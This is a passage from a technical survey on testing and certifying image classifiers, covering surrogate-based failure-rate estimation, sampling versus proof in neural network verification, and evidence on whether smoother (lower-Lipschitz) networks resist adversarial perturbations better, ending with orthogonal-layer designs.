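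The surrogate is a Gaussian process. Before any test, it treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with a correlation that depends on the distance between inputs. Moss and colleagues used the correlation e^(−h/ℓ) for two inputs at distance h, with ℓ about 0.9. After one test with result y, positive for failure and negative for success, the model predicts y · e^(−h/ℓ) at distance h from the test, with variance proportional to 1 − e^(−2h/ℓ). The test's influence falls to 90% at a distance of 0.1, 33% at 1 and 4% at 3. With many tests, the prediction is a weighted sum of all the results, and a logistic curve converts it into a probability of failure.

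This assumption is weaker than a Lipschitz bound in one respect. Over a short distance h, a typical function from this model changes by an amount proportional to √h, so its average slope grows without limit as h shrinks. The functions are continuous but have no Lipschitz constant. The model makes large changes over short distances improbable but does not rule them out.

Each round of the method adds three tests:

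- one where the surrogate is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted border between success and failure;
- one drawn at random from the predicted failure region.

All three choices favour inputs that are likely in operation, although for the first two this preference fades over time. The savings come mainly from locating the border, because the areas on either side then need few tests.

After 333 rounds, or 999 tests, Moss and colleagues found 571 failures, compared with about 6 expected from the same number of random approaches. They then applied the surrogate to a fine grid of approaches, weighted each predicted failure by its probability in operation, and estimated a failure rate of 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Plain random sampling takes about 17,000 tests to estimate this rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

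The runway detector's true failure rate is unknown, so the best evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from three artificial problems with known failure rates. With 999 tests each, the estimated rates were off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of their true values. When Moss and colleagues fitted the same surrogate to a regular grid of tests, the errors were 58%, 26% and 0.3%. Choosing the tests well matters, but all three problems have two inputs and a few large failure regions with simple borders, which suits the surrogate. With more inputs, the number of tests needed can again grow exponentially. The smoothness also applies only to angle and distance. An attacker who alters pixels changes neither, so the surrogate has no information about the altered images.

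### Extending a label across a small cell

Assumed regularity can also save labels instead of runs of the network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the input space into cells narrower than the shortest distance between two examples of different classes. They assume that the correct answer is constant within each cell, so one labelled example supplies the oracle for any number of new tests around it. The failure rate is then

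λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues estimate Opᵢ by smoothing the observed data into a probability density, and λᵢ by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they set λᵢ to 1, the worst case.

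This method measures the network's behaviour inside each cell, so it doesn't need to assume that the network is smooth. Its main assumption, which is the fourth premise of the argument that smoothness saves tests, is about the correct answers. It also assumes that inputs within a cell are equally likely, that the data represent operation, and that errors in the individual estimates are independent.

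| Data | Dimensions divided | Cells evaluated | Error on test set | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from an industry challenge | 2 | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 2 | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 2 | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 8, after compression | 170,000 | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| Small colour photographs | 16, after compression | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.4% |

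If the test set comes from the operational profile, its error rate estimates λ without any cells. For the sparse points, the cell-based estimate is almost ten times lower than that error rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the robustness of these classifiers, but their treatment of empty cells is also a likely cause. Where a cell contains no labelled example, they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct, so the cell counts as perfect even if the classifier is always wrong there. Consistent with this, the gap is smallest for the dense points, where fewer cells should be empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such failure regions would break their assumption and suggest focusing human labelling on them.

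The published confidence limits are also doubtful. For the challenge data, the upper limit at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.9%. Either the listed variances are standard deviations or the limits are too low.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, so Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers and evaluated only the most probable cells. The digits still took about 20 hours of computation and the photographs about 43. The estimates have no confidence limits. They exceed the test error because the method also tests small random changes to the pixels, which the original test images don't contain.

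In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) divide the images using the internal structure of the network instead of distances between inputs. Their statistical tests give an upper confidence limit on the remaining error rate of an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains. They calculate that three redundant two-channel modules, which must all agree, can keep the hazard rate below one per ten million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h.

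If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. About 30,000 failure-free tests of each detector then replace 300 million tests of the pair. But detectors trained on similar images may miss the same obstacles, which would make their joint miss rate much higher than one in 100 million.

### Predicting combinations from their parts

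*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a form of independence to test classifiers under combined disturbances such as blur, contrast and zoom. It gives each disturbance a severity from 0 to 5 and measures the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right. Three disturbances have 6³ = 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 that involve at most two disturbances and predicts the 125 that involve all three. With four disturbances, it runs 171 of 1,296.

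If disturbances act independently, the predicted accuracy under several at once is the product of the accuracies under each. In an example from Arif and colleagues, the classifier gets 90% of inputs right under one disturbance, 80% under a second and 70% under a third, so it should get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% right under all three. Real disturbances can interact, so TestifAI trains a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the measured results.

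Arif and colleagues tried TestifAI on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that might mean the same thing. Its aggregate error was below 7%, and it needed roughly 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier than testing every combination. Skipping the triple combinations saves 58% of the runs, and most of the remaining savings come from stopping a test once successive batches of inputs give nearly the same score. For the digits, the total fell from 2.16 million runs to about 600,000. Errors were larger in the most severe region, where all three disturbances have severity 3 or more and every score is a prediction, with the average off by up to 11 percentage points.

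These results are better evidence of weak interactions than of smoothness. Either property can hold without the other. Suppose accuracy drops from 95% to 10% when blur goes from severity 2 to 3, and blur acts independently of everything else. The scores are far from smooth, but the products are still exact. Suppose instead that accuracy is 1 − 0.006abc for severities a, b and c. Accuracy never changes by more than 15 percentage points between neighbouring levels. It is 100% in every test with one or two disturbances but 25% with all three at full severity, and no method could infer that drop from the tests TestifAI runs.

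A comparison by Arif and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the forest on equal numbers of combinations, chosen either simplest first or at random from all of them. If nearness were what mattered, the random choice should have done better, because it includes triple combinations, which lie closer to the ones the forest must predict. Instead, choosing the simplest first consistently gave smaller errors.

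The forest does use some similarity between severities, since each tree groups nearby levels together. But its predictions are averages of measured outcomes, so they cannot fall below the lowest measured score. If three disturbances together do more damage than the worst pair, the forest will overestimate accuracy, which is a safety concern. Arif and colleagues recommend running a few triple combinations where strong interactions seem likely.

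Each score is also an average over many inputs, so it can change gradually even though the answer for each image flips abruptly. A predictable average gives no certified radius for any image. Arif and colleagues also state that TestifAI does not apply to gradient-based attacks.

### An error region between the samples

The surrogate for the runway detector can miss a small region of failures surrounded by successes. Suppose the detector also failed at angles between 2.95 and 3.05 degrees and distances between 1.00 and 1.05 nautical miles. This region covers 0.02% of the domain but about 0.19% of approaches in the assumed operational profile, equal to a third of the estimated failure rate. If a tester spread 999 tests evenly over the domain, the chance that any landed in the region would be about 20%, compared with about 85% if the tester drew them at random from the profile.

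The search used by Moss and colleagues favours likely approaches, so it would probably do better than evenly spread tests. But if it missed the failure region, the surrogate would predict success there because the surrounding tests succeeded. Its stated uncertainty would not reveal the mistake, because with a fixed correlation formula that uncertainty depends only on where the tests are, not on their results. If the detector is rougher than the formula assumes, the surrogate is overconfident.

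A search can miss an entire failure region. Moss and colleagues used 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions. Choosing tests only to refine borders gave a 94% error in the estimated failure rate, while combining all three ways of choosing tests gave a 3.6% error.

A tester can use the surrogate without trusting it by fixing its predictions and comparing them with the detector's results on fresh random approaches. The true failure rate is at most the predicted rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If they agree on 1,000 approaches, the failure-free formula puts the disagreement rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Adding the predicted rate puts the detector's failure rate below 0.88%. This takes about 2,000 tests in all, and the same number of random tests without a surrogate would typically give a limit of about 1%. Almost all of the reduction in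 tests needed for the estimate therefore depends on trusting the assumed regularity, although testing with the surrogate still reveals far more failures for engineers to study.

### Sampling in place of proof

An annual competition for neural network verification tools is a harder test of the same assumption. In each task, a tool receives a network, a box of inputs and a required property. It must either show that the property holds throughout the box or find an input that violates it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools. Most compute bounds that hold for every input in the box, but SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, samples inputs from the box instead.

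SobolBox runs the network on evenly spread points, starts a local search from the points with the most extreme outputs, and treats the extremes it finds as bounds on the network's output. If those bounds satisfy the property, it returns a "safe" verdict, which the competition entry describes as "high-confidence but unsound". The method uses no Lipschitz constant, so it can't limit how much the output might change between the points.

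An earlier tool of this kind, *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025), takes only 20 samples per input, or 600 for a network with 30 inputs. If 600 independent random samples reveal no violation, the violating share of the box is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. In 30 dimensions, however, a smaller box 84% as wide in every direction fills only about 0.5% of the volume, so the violations could still extend across most of the range of every input. The local search makes finding them more likely only if the slope of the outputs leads toward them.

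| Task | Inputs | Correct "safe" verdicts | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with a two-level lattice structure | 2 | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 118 | 43 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 413 | 215 | 403 |
| Logic puzzles | 2 to 100 | 0 | 10 | 33 |

The results on the first three tasks are good, but on sentence classification, roughly half of SobolBox's "safe" verdicts were wrong. The count depends on how strictly the organisers check a violation. Rounding can make a violation appear on one machine and vanish on another, so they scored the tools twice, once with a tolerance of one millionth, as in the table, and once with none. With no tolerance, the incorrect results on this task fall from 403 to 21, and the total over all scored tasks falls from 437 to 55.

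The larger count is more credible. The winning tool proved 433 of the 1,080 sentence boxes safe and found violations in the other 647, but SobolBox received credit for 795 "safe" verdicts under the strict scoring. If the winning tool's results are correct, at least 362 of those verdicts are wrong.

The logic puzzles are close to the worst case for sampling. Each network encodes a logical formula, and a violation exists only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the values satisfy the formula. With 100 inputs, there are 2^100 possible combinations of 0s and 1s. SobolBox found 10 of the 50 violations. Kaulen and colleagues also count missing counterexamples as incorrect results, so the 33 errors on this task may not all be false "safe" verdicts.

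Tools that compute bounds for every input can also return wrong verdicts if their code has a bug. Another part of the competition has 50 tasks that all contain violations, some deliberately hard to find. CORA and NeuralSAT both rely on such bounds, but CORA wrongly returned "safe" on 18 of these tasks and NeuralSAT on 12. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network once on the input the tool supplies. A "safe" verdict has no equally simple check, and Kaulen and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of such verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition.

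## Whether smoother classifiers are harder to fool

A smaller L limits how far an attacker can move a classifier's scores, but simple numerical examples show that it doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy. Only experiments can show how much smoothness helps the networks people train in practice.

### Comparing the slope with the margin

Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and has to classify 2.5 as class 1 and −0.5 as class 2. It answers class 1 when its score is positive. With the score x − 2, L is 1 and the margin at 2.5 is 0.5, so an attacker has to move that input by 0.5. Multiplying the score by 100 raises L to 100 and the margin to 50, but the attacker still has to move the input by 0.5. With the score 10(x − 1), L is 10 and the margin is 15 at both inputs, so the attacker has to move either one by 1.5. This classifier is ten times as steep as the first, but the smallest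 move that fools it is three times as large.

Engineers often rescale a trained network's scores so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this leaves every certified radius unchanged.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the slope is also known. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have both an arbitrarily large margin at an input and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant around it. For example, a score of 50 could fall to −50 within a distance of 0.001.

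The scale of the scores does matter during training. Most classifiers learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. With two classes and a margin of m, the loss on a correctly classified input is ln(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.69 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5, so increasing the margin further barely reduces the loss. If L is 100, an input with a margin of 5 can be only 0.05 from the decision boundary. If L is 1, it has to be at least 5 away. Limiting L during training can therefore change the decision boundary, unlike rescaling the finished network.

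### Smooth scores with intricate boundaries

A small Lipschitz constant L doesn't by itself restrict what a classifier can decide. A classifier that outputs the signed distance to its decision boundary has an L of 1, however jagged the boundary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that such a classifier can perfectly separate any two classes that don't touch. Dividing an existing network's scores by its L also gives a 1-Lipschitz classifier that makes the same decisions.

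Suppose the two classes alternate in stripes 0.01 wide. The signed distance to the nearest stripe edge zigzags with slopes of 1 and -1 and stays within 0.005 of zero. Its Lipschitz constant L is 1, but an attacker never has to move an input by more than 0.005 to reach an edge. Béthune and colleagues also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on hard cases. One reproduced the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners on many scales. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels in place of the real ones.

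A different advantage of the signed distance is that its certified radius is exact. Suppose class 1 is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The signed distance is 1 minus the distance from the origin, so the input (0.6, 0) has a score of 0.4. The nearest point of the boundary is (1, 0), exactly 0.4 away. An attacker can reach that point in one step by following the slope for a distance equal to the score. Béthune and colleagues prove that no 1-Lipschitz score with the same decisions gives larger certified radii.

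Nobody can write this function down for real photographs, because the ideal boundary is unknown. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) shows that training can approximate the signed distance, given suitable examples from outside the class. The training loss rewards large scores of the right sign and adds a penalty for scores below a chosen margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that without such a penalty, training that maximizes only the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for wrong answers, can produce a classifier that is wrong almost half the time, even on two classes that don't overlap.

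### Robust classifiers with steep scores

The certified radius is a lower limit on how far an attacker has to move an input to change the classifier's answer. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example with one input of each class, at 0 and at 1, and a classifier that switches its answer at 0.5. The switch is a jump, so the function has no Lipschitz constant, but an attacker still has to move either input by 0.5. If the jump becomes a ramp from −1 at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501, the Lipschitz constant L is 1,000. The certified radius at either input is then 0.001, about 500 times smaller than the distance the attacker has to move it.

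The same gap appears in trained networks. Chiron and colleagues trained one with L limited to 128 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its Lipschitz bound certified only 0.77% of the test images as correct and robust to changes of Euclidean size 0.14. Yet the network classified 32.8% correctly even when AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, could make changes of the larger size of 0.5. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but the bound very probably misses most of the network's robustness.

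A local Lipschitz constant can close much of this gap. In the ramp example, the score is flat within 0.499 of the input at 1, so a local bound would give almost the full radius.

### Class separation and measured slopes

A classifier can be both accurate and robust only if inputs of different classes are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this separation in four image datasets. The table gives distances in the maximum norm, with brightness from 0 to 1.

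| Images | Usual attack size | Closest pair of training images from different classes | Closest test and training images from different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Except for a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, any two images of different classes are more than twice the usual attack size apart, so an attacker can't change both into the same image.

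Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier is possible in principle if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier picks the class with the highest score, where a class's score is minus the distance from the input x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. Moving x by a distance d changes each score by at most d/r. At an input of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at most −2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the highest score. For CIFAR-10 this would give a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

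However, the construction uses every possible member of each class, not just the training images. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which often misclassifies new photographs because a new photo of a cat may be closer to some training photo of a dog than to any training photo of a cat. The theorem shows that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists when the classes are separated, but it doesn't show how to find one.

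Yang and colleagues then compared networks from several training methods. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the current network at every step and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. TRADES, a related method, penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images, with a weight that sets the strength of the penalty. To measure the slope around a test image, Yang and colleagues searched within the attack radius for the largest value of the total change in the scores divided by the largest change in any pixel. They then averaged these values over the test images. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

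| Training method | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Penalty on slope | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Penalty on departures from linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

The robust networks are much smoother than the ordinary one, but a smaller slope doesn't always mean higher accuracy under attack. The slope penalty and TRADES with weight 1 gave nearly the same slope, yet TRADES gave twice the accuracy under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with weight 1 gave 2.4 times the slope that the slope penalty did, but its accuracy under attack was higher, at 79.9% compared with 62.1%. One likely reason is that the measurement doesn't divide the slope by the margin.

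Lowering the slope also stopped helping past a certain point. On handwritten digits, raising the TRADES weight from 3 to 6 in the smaller of two networks cut the slope from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7% and accuracy on the original images fell by 1.4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues made closer comparisons in a second experiment by retraining networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training to reduce overfitting. In nine of ten comparisons, the slope and the accuracy under attack moved in opposite directions. In the tenth, an ordinary network's accuracy under attack stayed at 0%. For TRADES with weight 6 on CIFAR-10, for instance, dropout cut the slope from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. With plain adversarial training on the same images, dropout instead made the network slightly steeper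 and slightly less robust.

A search can underestimate a network's steepest slope, but in 2025 Xu and Sivaranjani found the same association using proven upper bounds. They compared an ordinary network with a robustly trained one. At every radius they tried, the robustly trained network had the smaller local Lipschitz bound and attacks on it succeeded less often. Both results are still correlations, since robust training could make a network smoother and harder to fool without the smoothness making it harder to fool.

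### How adversarial training changes the loss

Standard adversarial training has no term for slope or curvature in its objective, so any smoothing is a by-product. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this smoothing by estimating how quickly the slope of an ordinary network's loss changed near each image, before and after fine-tuning on adversarially altered images. Fine-tuning greatly reduced this curvature, so the loss became almost linear around the images. This result is surprising because an early explanation of adversarial perturbations was that networks are too linear.

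Fine-tuning also greatly raised accuracy under attack. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 38.0% against an attack that took one step along the slope of the loss and 0.2% against one that took 20 steps. Afterward, it was 61.0% against the one-step attack and 56.9% against the 20-step attack. When the loss is nearly linear, the slope at the image already points toward the worst change, so further steps add little.

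Adversarial training has this effect only if the attack used during training is strong enough. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of steps in that attack. Accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0% with one or two steps, 45.9% with four, and 46.1% with 16. The networks trained against one or two steps had learned a jagged loss that made the weak attack fail, which is a case of gradient masking. With four or more steps, the loss departed from linearity about a hundred times less.

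### Penalizing slope and curvature

To find out whether smoothness itself causes robustness, researchers have added penalties for roughness to ordinary training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first worked out why curvature should matter. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the classifier makes an error, g is its slope at the image and ν is its curvature. In one dimension, the attacker has to move by a distance t for which

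g·t + ½·ν·t² = c.

If g and c are both 1, the distance is 1 without curvature, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. In many dimensions, the formula becomes upper and lower limits on the distance, which coincide when the loss curves most along its direction of steepest slope. Fine-tuned networks came close to meeting this condition.

They then trained networks with CURE, a penalty on the change in the slope of the loss between an image and a point a short step away. CURE doesn't directly train the network to classify that nearby point correctly, so it tests the effect of smoothness more cleanly than adversarial training does. It raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.0% to 36.3% in a smaller network and to 41.4% in a wider one, slightly below adversarial training. The wider network's accuracy barely changed when the attack took more steps, and an attack that didn't use gradients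 did no better, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

Qin and colleagues used a related penalty. They predicted the loss near each image with a straight line, based on the loss's value and slope at the image, and penalized the largest difference between the predicted and actual loss within the attack radius. They also penalized the slope itself. The following table compares these methods with adversarial training. The rows use different networks and attacks, so only results within the same row can be compared.

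| Penalty | Images | Accuracy under attack with penalty | Accuracy under attack with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, smaller network (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Curvature, wider network (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Nonlinearity and slope (Qin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 49.8% |
| Nonlinearity and slope (Qin and colleagues) | ImageNet | 47.0% | 39.7% |

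The network with the best result on ImageNet was also more accurate on the original images than the adversarially trained one, and it took 7 hours to train instead of 36. But when the attack was four times as large, accuracy was only about 6% with both methods. Yang and colleagues got a much weaker result from the same kind of penalty, 22.1% on CIFAR-10, so the penalty's effect seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

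A penalty on nonlinearity also limits the slope, because the cross-entropy loss can't be negative. If the loss were exactly linear around an image, a change that raised it by some amount would have an opposite change that lowered it by the same amount, so the rise couldn't exceed the loss at the image. More generally, if the loss at the image is ℓ and the loss differs from a linear function by at most γ within the attack radius, the loss can't exceed 2ℓ + 2γ there. If ℓ is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.3. The network then assigns at least 74% probability to the right class, so the attack fails. Qin and colleagues prove related but more complicated limits.

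In practice, penalizing the slope as well still helped. On ImageNet, the nonlinearity penalty alone gave 41.3% accuracy under attack, and adding the slope penalty raised this to 47.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.1%. Qin and colleagues didn't report a network with only the slope penalty, so their results can't fully separate the two effects.

Other researchers had tried penalizing only the slope, with mixed results. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that earlier versions were not competitive with strong adversarial training, but that a new version does about as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that such a penalty can lead to gradient masking. For example, a penalty on the slope at the training images would be zero if the score were flat within 0.001 of every image, even if it were very steep beyond that.

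*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) showed that this penalty is more effective than previously thought. On ImageNet, penalizing the slope on unaltered images gave 52% accuracy under attack, compared with 56% for leading adversarial training, and used 60% as much computation. The penalty worked well only with smooth activation functions, which are the functions a network applies between its layers. This is probably because the slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly within a tiny distance of a training image, whereas smooth activations make the slope at the image a better guide to the slopes around it.

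This is the most direct evidence that reducing slope makes a network harder to fool, because the network never trains on an altered image. The same researchers also improved robustness by concentrating the slopes on the edges of objects, without directly penalizing the slopes' overall size. Robustness therefore depends on which pixels the scores respond to as well as on the total slope.

### Smooth activation functions

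Replacing ReLU with a smooth function is a simpler way to make a network mathematically smoother. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) did this for a 50-layer ImageNet classifier trained against one-step attacks. Under a 200-step attack, the classifier's accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU, a smooth alternative. Accuracy on the original images also rose by 0.9 points.

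Xie and colleagues then separated the effect of smoothness on training from its effect on the finished network. Training uses the slope of each activation function both to find attacks and to update the weights. To do this, they kept ReLU in the network but replaced its slope with that of a smooth approximation, Parametric Softplus, in one or both of these calculations.

| Where Parametric Softplus replaced ReLU | Accuracy under attack |
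|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0% |
| Slopes for finding attacks in training | 34.5% |
| Slopes for updating the weights | 35.8% |
| Slopes for both | 36.9% |
| Slopes for both, and the network itself | 38.7% |

The fourth network in the table is still a ReLU network, so it isn't smooth. Better gradients during training therefore account for 3.9 of the 5.7 points gained, and the smoothness of the network itself accounts for at most the remaining 1.8.

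Later work found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), SiLU added about one point on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the other activations changed when the training set included extra unlabeled images. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that ReLU usually beat smooth activations in basic adversarial training, although SiLU helped with more advanced methods. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low curvature reduces the late-training drop in robust accuracy on new images. This held even for activations with kinks, so differentiability can't be the whole explanation.

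*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that, in two network designs, robustness rises with an activation's largest second derivative up to about 4 and falls above about 10. But SiLU, whose largest second derivative is only 0.5, gave a better result on ImageNet than Parametric Softplus, whose largest second derivative is 2.5 as Xie and colleagues used it. The range from 4 to 10 is therefore not a general rule.

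The scaling objection applies here too. Parametric Softplus is ln(1 + e^(αx))/α, and its largest second derivative is α/4, so raising α from 1 to 10 makes the activation ten times as curved. However, a network with α = 1 can compute the same function if the weights entering each neuron are ten times as large and those leaving it are a tenth as large. The curvature of an activation can therefore affect robustness only through the weights that training finds, which helps explain why the results vary so much with the training method.

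### Changing only the limit on L

The most direct test of the original argument is to train the same network several times with different limits on L. Chiron and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, then attacked the networks using AutoAttack with changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5. The last column of the table is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on the original images.

| Limit on L | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
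|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 75% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 66% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 54% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 48% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 37% |

Each tighter limit made the network's correct answers harder to overturn. This may be partly because the smoothest network gets only the easier images right. But accuracy under attack peaks at L = 4, because going from 4 to 1 loses more correct answers than it protects. The argument assumes that the smoother classifier gets about as many inputs right as the rougher one, which is not true here.

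Chiron and colleagues propose LiST, a method that adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this happened at about L = 35, with 86.6% accuracy on the original images and 43.3% under attack. Requiring a larger lead for the right class during training lowered accuracy on the original images to 76.9% but raised accuracy under attack to 53.0%.

Other experiments come closer to holding accuracy fixed. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks that both classify about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One has a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Under attack, the first network's accuracy fell more gradually, and fooling it took larger changes to the images. However, the two networks were trained with different algorithms, so the bound may not be the only cause of the difference.

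*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalizes slopes only near the training inputs, in networks that compare each input with stored reference points. Over the useful range of penalty strengths, accuracy on the original images stayed within one percentage point of the baseline on three image datasets. Limiting the slope where inputs occur can therefore reduce accuracy much less than limiting it everywhere.

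Chiron and colleagues' comparison also suggests that a global limit is stricter than robustness requires. An adversarially trained network with no limit on L classified 87.0% of the original images correctly and 61.9% under the same attack. The second figure is higher than any of their constrained networks achieved. Nobody knows its global Lipschitz constant, but an attacker who can make only small changes can exploit only the network's slopes near real images.

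## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a trained network is hard to compute, but a designer can limit it in advance. Computing a certified radius then takes one run of the network, one subtraction and one division. The designer needs layers that can't amplify a change in their input, and a training method that produces margins large enough for the certificates to be useful.

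### Layers that cannot amplify a change

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its successive layers, so a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is a 1-Lipschitz network. Multiplying the final scores by 4 changes the limit to 4. In the Euclidean norm, a linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if the spectral norm of its weight matrix is at most 1. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

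Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm meets this condition but can leave the other singular values well below 1. If each of 32 layers shrinks a change to 90% of its size, the change reaches the scores at about 3% of its original size. The gradients used to adjust the weights during training shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a 1-Lipschitz network for locating objects in images, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1. A square matrix W whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal, which means that WᵀW is the identity matrix I. Multiplying a vector x by W preserves its length, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

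ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but loses part of the signal by turning every negative number into zero. The two-layer ReLU network for the absolute value of x has a product bound of 2, although its true constant is 1. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often use MaxMin instead, which sorts pairs of numbers and so preserves the length of its input. To compute the absolute value with MaxMin, the first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has length |x|. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Each step has a constant of 1, so the product bound is 1, equal to the true constant.

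### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes every weight separately, so a matrix that was orthogonal before the step usually isn't afterwards. Brau and colleagues distinguish three remedies, which act on the loss, on the weights or on the training step itself.

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W, proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on this penalty replaces every singular value s of W with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeated steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Repeating the step until it converges after every training update would take too much computation, so in practice the matrices are only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has a largest singular value of 1.02, the product bound on the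 network's Lipschitz constant is 1.88, and a certified radius computed with a constant of 1 is almost twice what the bound justifies.

A parameterisation guarantees orthogonality by training a different set of numbers and calculating the weights from them. The Cayley transform takes any square matrix θ, forms A = θ − θᵀ, and uses the weights

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Suppose θ has rows (2, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). If θ were used directly as the weight matrix, it would stretch the vector (1, 0) to about twice its length. A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the formula gives W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. It sends (3, 4) to (−1.4, 4.8), and both vectors have length 5.

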